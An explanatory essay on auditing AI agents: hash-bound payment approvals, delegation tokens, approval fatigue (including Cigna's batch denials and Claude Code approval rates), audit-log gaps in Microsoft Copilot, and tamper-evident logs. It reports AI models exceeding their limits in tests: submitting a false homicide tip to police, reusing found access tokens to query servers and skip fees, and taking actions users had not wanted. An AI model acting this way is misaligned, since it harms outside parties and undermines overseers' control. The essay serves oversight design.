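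Even precise instructions would have established only Anthropic's permission. The police had invited tips from people who knew something about the murder, and Anthropic could not extend that invitation to a model that knew nothing about it. When an agent acts on somebody else's system, the approval record should include the basis for using that system as well as the company's internal permission.

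The model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that, according to the police, Anthropic notified them on 7 October. A note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. Anthropic published the report on 9 October.

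The evidence therefore existed from the start, but nobody had looked for this kind of action. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, writes that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests in which the models were not supposed to have internet access. It later widened the search to other runs that could have reached the internet, looking for severe incidents first and milder ones afterwards. The review was unfinished when Anthropic published. The report does not give the number of transcripts reviewed or incidents found, so outsiders cannot tell how common such actions are.

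Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. This was partly luck for the police tip, which the police system marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms its new monitoring works. In Anthropic's tests, the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is a reasonable start, but the next gap in an instruction may not resemble any of these cases.

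### Tying an approval to one action

A precise approval is of little use if the software then does something else. Suppose the employee had approved the payment an hour earlier, when the supplier file still listed the old account, ending in 4417. The records agent then changed the file, and the money went to the new account, ending in 9032. The approval record would look valid unless somebody compared the account numbers.

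Software can make that comparison automatically with a hash, a short string calculated from a longer piece of data. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same one. The procedure has four steps:

1. The harness writes out the payment in a fixed format, with the payee, amount, currency, account number, invoice and a unique payment reference. The format has to be fixed because "48000" and "48,000.00" would give different hashes.
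2. The harness calculates the hash and shows the payment to the employee.
3. If the employee approves, their device signs the hash together with their identity, the time and an expiry time. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check.
4. Just before paying, the payment software calculates the hash of the payment it is about to send and compares it with the signed one.

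The software releases the money only if H(*a′*) = H(*a*), where *a* is the approved payment, *a′* is the outgoing payment and H is the hash function. It also checks that the signature is valid and that the approval has not expired, been withdrawn or already been used. If the account is 4417 in the approved payment and 9032 in the outgoing one, the hashes differ and the payment fails. The harness should log the failure, because somebody needs to find out why the account changed.

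The hash has to cover the account number itself. Many payment systems store only a supplier's code in the payment request and look up the account just before paying. A hash of "pay supplier 214 €48,000" would stay the same after the records agent changed the file, so the check would pass. For the same reason, approval of a command that runs a script should cover the script's contents as well as its name.

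A rule that each approval can be used only once might have blocked the retry after the bank's system timed out. The approval should allow repeated attempts at the same payment, under the same reference, but only one transfer.

The employee's secret key should be on a phone or security key that the agent cannot operate. If the harness held the key, a valid signature would show only that the harness had produced it.

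European payment law already requires something similar for many online payments. Since 2019, banks have had to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, generate a code specific to both, and invalidate the code if either changes.

None of this would have stopped the fraud in the original example. The new account, 9032, was already in the supplier file when the agent proposed the payment. The employee therefore approved a payment to that account and the money went there, so the hashes would have matched. The fault was in the screen, which didn't show that the account had changed.

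The signature could make things worse for the employee, since the company would have strong proof that they had approved an account the screen never mentioned. To be fair to the employee, the device should also sign a hash of the saved screen image, so that an investigator could establish that what the employee approved did not match what the screen showed. Warning the employee in time would still have required a better screen.

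### Whose name goes in the log?

Letting an agent use an employee's login is often the quickest way to give it access to a system. If the agent then changes a supplier's bank details, the accounting software records that the employee did it, even if the employee was away at the time. Mistakes of this kind can ruin lives. In Britain's Horizon scandal, the Post Office prosecuted branch managers using records from a system in which outside engineers could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch.

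Giving the agent its own login solves that problem, but the log then correctly records that the accounts agent made the change without recording whom the agent was working for.

A valid credential doesn't prove permission either. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server behind it. The model also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee. The servers accepted these tokens, so they may well have logged the requests as coming from the map and the dashboard. The police had even less information, because the tip form identified nobody, and they did not know about the submission until Anthropic told them.

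A technical standard called RFC 8693 can put both names in one token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2020 as an extension to OAuth, a widely used system for granting limited access without sharing a password. The agent's software sends an authorisation server a token for the employee and another for the agent, and receives a new token in exchange. In the new token, the `sub` field (for "subject") identifies the employee and the `act` field (for "actor") identifies the agent. When the accounts agent hands the job to the records agent, the token can show the whole chain:

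```
{
  "sub": "employee-27",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "accounts-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the records agent, which is now acting on the employee's behalf, and the inner one identifies the accounts agent, which did so previously.

RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, where the new token identifies only the employee, so an auditor should check which form the company uses. The inner names, which identify earlier actors, are only for information. A service must ignore them and decide whether to grant access from the subject and the current actor. The authorisation server could refuse to issue a token for the accounts agent's hand-off of its blocked edit to the records agent. But once the records agent had a token, nothing in these access rules would make the supplier database block the edit, although the token would help an investigator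 see the workaround afterwards.

The token would show only that the agent was using employee 27's authority, perhaps under an instruction given months before, not that the employee had approved the edit.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth to make the delegation explicit. This is a research proposal, not a standard. One token would identify the user, another would identify and describe the agent, and a delegation token would link them and state what the user allows the agent to do. A service could check all three before acting.

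NIST is at an early stage too. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a non-binding concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on a possible project. The questions included how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them.

### A proposal for recording the whole chain

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a way to connect a person's request to everything that agents do as a result. It was submitted to the IETF in May 2026 as an individual draft, which is a proposal and not a standard. That version was due to expire on 19 November 2026.

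The draft has four types of record. Interaction records contain the conversation with the user, including approvals and refusals. Action records show what happened at the system where the action took effect. Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and with what limits. Authorisation transition records show each change in what an agent may do, such as a new grant, an approval, a withdrawal or an expiry. An auditor could put the transition records in order and work out what the accounts agent was allowed to do at 10:02:31.

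The user's software, the agent and the outside service would each produce separate records, linked by a shared trace identifier. For the supplier payment, the bank would record the request it received, so the company would not have to rely on the agent's description of what it sent. The scheme does not protect against a service that refuses to keep records or operators who all collude, as the draft acknowledges.

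The draft's sample records, which all have the same trace identifier, contain faults that an auditor could find, probably by accident on the draft's part. In one record, an agent uses permission to write to the calendar to create an entry at 10:00:00. In another, the user grants that permission at 10:02:00, so in a real run the agent would have acted two minutes before the approval. At 10:01:00 the agent also gives a sub-agent permission to send email, though none of the samples shows that the agent had that permission itself. The samples are only illustrations, but the same faults could easily go unnoticed in a real system that logs events separately.

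The sample approval is also broad, because it lets the agent write to the calendar in general. A similar approval for payments would cover any supplier, amount and account. A company using this format for the €48,000 payment would need to add a hash of the approved payment. The draft is not yet consistent about identity. Its text makes a human user the subject of every token in a run, but its sample token has the agent as the subject.

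Passing the full chain to the bank also reveals the name of every employee and agent that worked on an invoice, which the bank does not need. A stable identifier could also let outsiders follow one person's activity across many services. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with a meaningless identifier when a request leaves the company, and keeping the key inside the company. An investigator could still recover the names if the company kept the key for as long as the bank kept its records.

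### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced with a group of payment and technology companies in September 2025, uses signed approvals, called mandates, for purchases by AI agents. A customer who is present at the time of purchase signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. To have the agent buy something later, the customer signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present.

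The cart mandate is the stronger evidence, because the shop, the customer and the bank can all check that the purchase matches what the customer signed. An intent mandate works like the finance director's standing permission, and its value as evidence depends on its conditions. Suppose a customer signs an intent mandate for two concert tickets at up to €200, and the agent buys two seats behind a pillar for €190. The signature would prove that the customer set the price limit and that the agent kept to it, but the customer could still fairly complain about the view.

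## When does a recorded approval show that someone really decided?

A signature can prove which payment an employee accepted, but it would be just as valid if they had clicked without reading the screen. A single approval rarely shows whether they read it, so an investigator has to look at how the same person handled many requests, especially those that should have been refused.

### How approval becomes routine

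Most requests are harmless, so someone who checks them carefully almost always finds nothing wrong. Suppose the employee handles 60 supplier payments each morning and one payment in 2,000 is fraudulent. They would meet a fraud about once every 33 mornings. At two minutes per payment, the checks would take two hours each morning.

Checking could still be worthwhile for the company. If the average payment is €20,000, the expected loss on an unchecked payment is €10, while two minutes of staff time costs perhaps €1. But the company bears that loss, not the employee who has to meet the deadline. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it.

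People look less closely at requests after answering many of them, which engineers call approval fatigue. Even without fatigue, people are more likely to miss a problem when problems are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

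Automation bias is a separate problem, because it can affect a person's first approval. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where they follow the machine's advice against other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges.

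Training in AI does not reliably stop people from accepting its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received sound advice and scored about 85% on average. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%, although they were free to ignore it.

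### Cigna's medical directors

In 2022 the US health insurer Cigna refused to pay for a Maryland man's $350 blood test, saying it was not medically necessary. One of the company's medical directors, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that the doctor had probably never opened the patient's file. Cigna had a list, known as PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software picked out claims that did not match the list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50 claims took about ten seconds.

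The evidence came largely from Cigna's monthly scorecards, which tracked how many cases its doctors cleared. The totals would have raised suspicion even without timings. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor working eight hours a day on nothing else would have had less than ten seconds for each.

Cost explains much of this. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. The list made refusing cheap too. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review. No doctor would read the patients' files under either policy, but Cigna estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million.

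Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law.

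That lawsuit has produced an important ruling on what counts as a decision. Cigna's insurance policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its process kept this promise because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that Cigna could not read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also wrote that, on the plaintiffs' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

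The judge had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved this way. He also dismissed several claims. Three of the six plaintiffs lost the claims that depended on PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal generates a separate letter, and Cigna had no such letters for them. They suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system but had no evidence to contradict its records.

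The case is ongoing. According to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, the lawyers were still questioning witnesses, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

Fast refusals can be reasonable. If doctors carefully decide that a test is never useful for certain diagnoses, they may not need to consider every claim afresh. In that case they have approved a rule, like the finance director's standing permission for supplier payments. The record should name the rule and the doctors who wrote it, because a doctor's signature on each letter suggests that someone considered that patient's case.

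### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

European courts face a similar problem under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them. A company can avoid the rule by adding a human reviewer, so a court may have to decide whether the reviewer took a meaningful part in the decision.

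On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that human involvement was more than symbolic when it deactivated some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found this insufficient, partly because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

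The Dutch court expected the company to prove that its reviewers had made a real contribution, so it did not need a figure like 1.2 seconds. A log with two employees' names and the times of their clicks would probably not have been enough. European data-protection authorities ask in their guidance whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, so a company would also need records of the reviewers' training, the evidence they saw and the cases in which they disagreed with the software.

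### Approval figures for coding agents

The most detailed current data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its standard manual mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a newer figure of 97%, and Anthropic argued that such a high rate suggests many people click by reflex.

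The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because a careful reviewer would approve just as many commands if 97% of them were safe. A better clue is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some things before answering. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a single command, and users may have rejected many harmless plans just because they didn't like them.

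In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work, and replaced the command shown in one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though hasty testers may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

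The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people may take more care with their own code. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most manual prompts with auto mode, in which an automated check decides whether each action is allowed. Still, even if developers caught three times as many such commands at work, they would miss more than half.

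The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a tired human reviewer would have helped very little. The check did less well in Anthropic's earlier tests, where it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

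Approval rates also exclude actions that never triggered a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. An approval record should therefore show whether a person, a standing rule or an automated check allowed each action.

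Experienced users supervise differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that Claude does before it stops or the user steps in.

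Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption. Many interruptions had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures how many harmful actions people failed to stop.

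### Counting the interventions that nobody made

Suppose three reviewers each receive the same 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B rejects 30 requests, including 16 of the harmful ones. Reviewer C also rejects 30, but picks them at random.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests rejected |
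|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 97% | 16 | 4 | 14 |
| C | 97% | About 1 | About 19 | About 29 |

Reviewer B misses 20% of the harmful requests, A misses all of them, and C does hardly better than A. A manager who saw only the approval rates couldn't see these differences, because the rates are similar for all three reviewers and identical for B and C. The manager could use the rates to spot a reviewer who never refuses anything, but not to identify a good reviewer.

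Many systems make this worse by logging only interventions. B's log would show 30 rejections but omit the four harmful requests that got through. A's log would be empty, as would the log of a reviewer who had received 1,000 harmless requests. To calculate a miss rate, the company needs to know how many harmful requests each person could have stopped, so the log must include every decision point, whatever the person did.

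For each proposed action, the log should record when the person could first see it, what they could do about it and when it became too late to intervene. This matters most when an agent runs without asking for approval and the only control is a stop button. If the agent announced that it was deleting a folder and began half a second later, the user had no real chance to stop it, and it would be unfair to blame them for not doing so.

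Someone also has to work out which approved requests were harmful. Complaints and incidents reveal some, but often very few. Cigna, for example, expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, so a low number of successful appeals would have been weak evidence that few refusals were wrong. Anthropic's 52 real cases are all actions that employees refused or later flagged, so they also leave out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

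The company could also recheck a random sample of approved requests, but the sample has to be large when harm is rare. B approved 970 requests, four of them harmful. An auditor who rechecked 100 of the 970 would have a 65% chance of finding none of the four.

### Testing reviewers with known cases

Planting harmful requests among the real ones is more efficient, because the company already knows the right answer. Airport security does this in X-ray screening, where software adds images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags and the screener finds out afterwards that the threat was artificial.

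For supplier payments, the company could create 20 fake requests with suspicious changes of bank details and spread them over several weeks. The harness must be unable to pay them, even if the employee approves them. The log should mark them as tests in a field that the employee can't see, so that an investigator doesn't later mistake them for real fraud.

If the employee stops 16 of the 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%. But 20 cases are few, and luck could account for a good part of the result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson method, which Anthropic used for its interruption rates, works well for small samples:

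(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of tests (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the employee might miss between 8% and 42% of harmful requests. If the employee had caught 160 out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

Twenty tests are therefore too few for ranking employees. A colleague who caught 12 would have an interval from about 39% to 78%, which overlaps heavily with the first employee's, so the difference could easily be chance. The company would do better to combine the results of everyone who uses the same screen to test whether the approval process works. If ten employees together catch 100 of 200 planted frauds, the company should redesign the screen before blaming anyone.

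The formula assumes that the employee is equally likely to catch each test, but Anthropic's testers became much less likely to reject a dangerous command as their sessions went on. Testing only at the start of the day would therefore make the process look better than it is.

### Fast experts, obvious tests and too many prompts

A quick approval may reflect expertise, since an experienced developer can recognise a harmless command in under a second. Test cases help to settle whether it does, because a reviewer's speed is not a concern if they still catch nearly every problem. The pattern of times also helps, because someone who is really reading will usually slow down for an unusual request. Taking four seconds over every payment would therefore be more worrying than taking two seconds over most and several minutes over a few. However, even an expert cannot assess a medical file without opening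 it.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, especially if the company writes them all from one template, and then score well while missing real fraud. Artificial cases can be easier to catch, even for software. Anthropic's automated check missed 5.7% of invented attempts to leak data but 17% of the real actions that went too far, although the two sets also involved different kinds of action. The company can make the tests more realistic by basing them on past incidents and near misses. It can also compare the test results with real frauds discovered later. If employees catch 90% of the tests but only two of the next ten real frauds, the tests are too easy.

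Even realistic tests change what they measure. Wolfe and colleagues found that people are better at spotting things they see more often, so adding 20 planted frauds to a stream that has almost none will probably make employees more alert. The measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate without tests. Because the extra alertness is useful, this is a good reason to keep testing permanently.

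The most serious difficulty is that every additional prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Twenty tests among 1,000 requests add little to the workload, but a company that responds to a bad result by demanding more approvals may make its oversight worse. Shi and DiFranzo recommend placing checkpoints before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects other people. Such actions may be a small minority. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude classified only 0.8% of a large sample of tool calls as apparently irreversible.

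The company could let the harness pay routine supplier invoices to accounts it has paid many times, within limits that the finance director has approved, and hold only the unusual ones for the employee to review. The employee might then see three requests a morning instead of 60 and have time to phone the supplier about each. The company would still need to log the other 57 and recheck some of them, because the employee would never see a fraud that the rules treated as routine.

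## How can records be kept complete and protected from alteration?

The 57 payments that no employee saw can be rechecked only if the log contains all of them and nobody has changed the entries. A log can fail in four ways, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

| Failure | In the supplier payment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the event | The harness paid the supplier but wrote no entry | Write an entry before acting; compare the log with outside records, such as bank statements |
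| Somebody deleted or overwrote the record | The server kept entries for 30 days, and the supplier complained on day 45 | Longer retention, copies elsewhere and a quick way to stop deletion |
| Somebody altered the record | A manager changed the account number in the log from 9032 to 4417 | Hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees, with outsiders holding recent hashes |
| The record was false from the start | An entry says the supplier confirmed the account by phone, but nobody rang | Keep the agent from writing the log; compare entries with other sources |

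### Events that nobody recorded

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's files and answer questions about them. When it summarises a file for an employee, the company's audit log should show which file it read. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that the log left this out if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he was only trying to produce log entries to test a product, so other users could have triggered the fault by accident. An employee about to join a competitor could also have used it deliberately to keep the files they read out of the log.

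heise online's *AI assistant* describes the result as an empty entry, not a missing one. Either way, an investigator could not have told which file Copilot had read.

The only detailed account of Microsoft's response comes from Korman. He reported the fault at once, and Microsoft rated it "important" and told him a full fix would be out on 17 August. Microsoft did not give the fault a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track software flaws, because the fix would reach customers automatically and the rating was below "critical". On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

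OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists no specific harm, but this is weak reassurance because the flaw removed the evidence that would reveal harm. Microsoft made this worse by staying silent about the flaw. A company that doesn't know about the gap in its logs will take a missing entry from early August 2025 as proof that nobody used Copilot to read the file, when it can't tell from the log whether anyone did.

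A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes how researchers at the software company Datadog made changes that should have been logged according to Microsoft's documentation, waited 24 hours and searched for the entries. Four kinds of entry were missing: changes to an agent's login requirements, changes to its logging settings, sharing the agent and publishing it. Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users, switched off conversation recording and extracted its data without leaving a record of any of these steps.

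Microsoft had fixed all four by early October 2025, but in November Datadog found that two were missing again. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but Knowles reported that the two events were still not being logged consistently. Other companies can run Datadog's test, and should repeat it after software updates because fixed gaps can return.

Such tests cover only the actions that somebody thinks to try. The company can also compare the log with the bank's list of payments every night. If a payment is missing from the log, either the logging failed or the payment bypassed the harness, and the company needs to investigate in both cases.

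The harness can prevent many gaps by writing an entry before it acts. Before sending €48,000, for example, it would record the planned payment and wait for the log server to confirm that the entry was stored. It would then send the payment and record the result. If the harness crashed halfway, the first entry would have no matching result, so somebody would know to check with the bank. However, if the log server fails, all payments stop. An hour's delay is acceptable for invoices, but not for a system that controls a moving vehicle, which should save its entries locally and send them later.

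### Flight 1282 and the two-hour recorder

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed the plane with its cockpit voice recorder undamaged, but the recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and ran for as long as the aircraft had power. The airline's manual required the pilots to stop it by pulling a circuit breaker. They did not, and by the time maintenance staff arrived, the recorder had overwritten the whole flight. According to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the surviving audio began about an hour and 20 minutes after the blowout.

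The flight data recorder had kept everything, so investigators knew what the aircraft did, but they lost evidence about the crew. The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone, and without the audio the NTSB could not determine whether noise was the only cause. It therefore could not say whether the remedy was better equipment, procedures or training.

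Overwritten recordings had hampered more than 20 of the board's investigations since October 2018, many of them into near-collisions on runways. A crash usually cuts the recorder's power and so preserves the sound, but after a near miss the aircraft may keep flying while the recorder overwrites it. Investigators are therefore most likely to lose the recordings of near misses, which offer lessons without any deaths.

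The board asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018. Europe has required them on large new aircraft since 2021, and the US Congress followed in May 2024. *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice issued in August 2026 by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the current US timetable. Airliners built since 16 May 2025 must already have 25-hour recorders. Older airliners must have them by 16 May 2030, so many US airliners can still fly with two-hour recorders until then. For other new aircraft that need a voice recorder, the rule starts in February 2027 for heavier models and February 2029 for lighter ones.

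Starting with more capacity would have been cheaper. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) estimates that a 25-hour recorder for a new aircraft costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the recorder on an existing aircraft means buying a new unit for about $25,000, or about $582 million for all 23,273 US aircraft that carry one. Congress's deadline covers only airliners, so the actual total should be lower.

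Even 25 hours is too short if nobody reports an incident until two days later, so somebody still has to stop the recording. Alaska Airlines has since made dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers responsible for stopping it, as well as pilots, who are busy with other tasks after an emergency. A company with AI agents needs a similar procedure. Anyone who receives a complaint about a payment should be able to suspend deletion of the related records without waiting for a manager to decide whether the complaint is justified.

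The same accident also involved work that nobody recorded. Boeing workers had opened the door plug in the factory to allow a repair nearby, which meant removing the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody created the record. The plug went back without its bolts, no inspector checked it, and the investigation did not establish who had opened it. Keeping records for longer would not have helped, because this one never existed. It would have been safer to prevent workers from starting the job until they had opened a record, just as the harness should not send a payment until it has logged the payment.

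### Hash chains and signatures

To detect alterations, software can link log entries with hashes, the short strings that change completely if one digit of the data changes. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format for agents that does this. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and it expired in September 2026. The method works as follows:

1. The software writes the first entry in a fixed format.
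2. It calculates that entry's hash and includes it as a field in the second entry.
3. It calculates the hash of the complete second entry, including that field, and puts it in the third.
4. It continues in this way, so that each entry contains the hash of the one before.

Each entry *n* contains a hash of the previous one, *p*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function and *e*ₙ₋₁ is the whole previous entry. Suppose entry 6 records that the supplier's account changed from 4417 to 9032, and a manager later edits it to hide the change. The hash of entry 6 will no longer match the one stored in entry 7, so anyone who checks the chain will find the break. Deleting entry 6 also breaks the chain.

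But the manager could recalculate the hash in entry 7, then the one in entry 8, and so on to the end. An ordinary computer can do this for a million entries in seconds. A hash chain alone reveals a change only if the person who made it can't rewrite all the later entries.

Digital signatures make a log harder to rewrite. If the log software signs every entry, the manager can't produce valid signatures for altered entries without the secret key. But if the manager runs the log server and has access to the key, they can sign the false history too.

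Deleting entries from the end of a chain is also easy, because no later entries refer to them. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record, so an investigator would notice if the last few entries were missing. But if somebody deleted the whole session, an investigator would need evidence from elsewhere that it had taken place.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check when only one entry matters. To show a court that the €48,000 payment is in the log, the company might have to produce every entry from the payment onwards, including other suppliers' details. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log of eight entries:

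1. The software hashes each entry, giving *h*₁ to *h*₈.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, giving *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈.
3. It does the same with those four, giving *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈.
4. It combines the last two into a single hash, called the root.

Changing any entry changes the root. If the payment is entry 5, the company can prove it is in the log by giving the auditor the entry and three hashes: *h*₆, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₂₃₄. The auditor hashes entry 5, combines the result with *h*₆ to get *h*₅₆, combines that with *h*₇₈ to get *h*₅₆₇₈, and combines that with *h*₁₂₃₄ to get the root. If this root matches the one the auditor already holds, entry 5 was in the log, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing any of the other seven entries.

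Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of about a million entries (2²⁰) has 20 levels of pairing, so a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang's PunkGo software uses this structure, and its proofs in a log of 10,000 entries contain 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted Merkle trees for logs that keep growing. In a log of 80 million events, the prototype needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

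They also showed how to prove that a log has had entries added but none changed or removed. Suppose an auditor received the root yesterday, when the log had four entries, and receives a new one today, when it has eight. Yesterday's root was *h*₁₂₃₄. The company supplies *h*₅₆₇₈, and the auditor combines the two. If the result is today's root, the first four entries are unchanged. If somebody has altered entry 2 since yesterday, the company cannot supply any hash that produces today's root.

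### Why outsiders must hold the root

The second proof works only if the auditor has yesterday's root. If every copy of it is inside the company, an administrator can alter entry 2, rebuild the tree, sign the new root and delete the old one, and the new log would pass every check.

Zhang acknowledges this limit in PunkGo, which protects the log against the agent but not against someone with full control of the computer. PunkGo is intended for people who run agents on their own machines, and they usually have that control. The owner could therefore rely on the log to see what an agent did, but it would be weaker evidence for anyone who suspected the owner.

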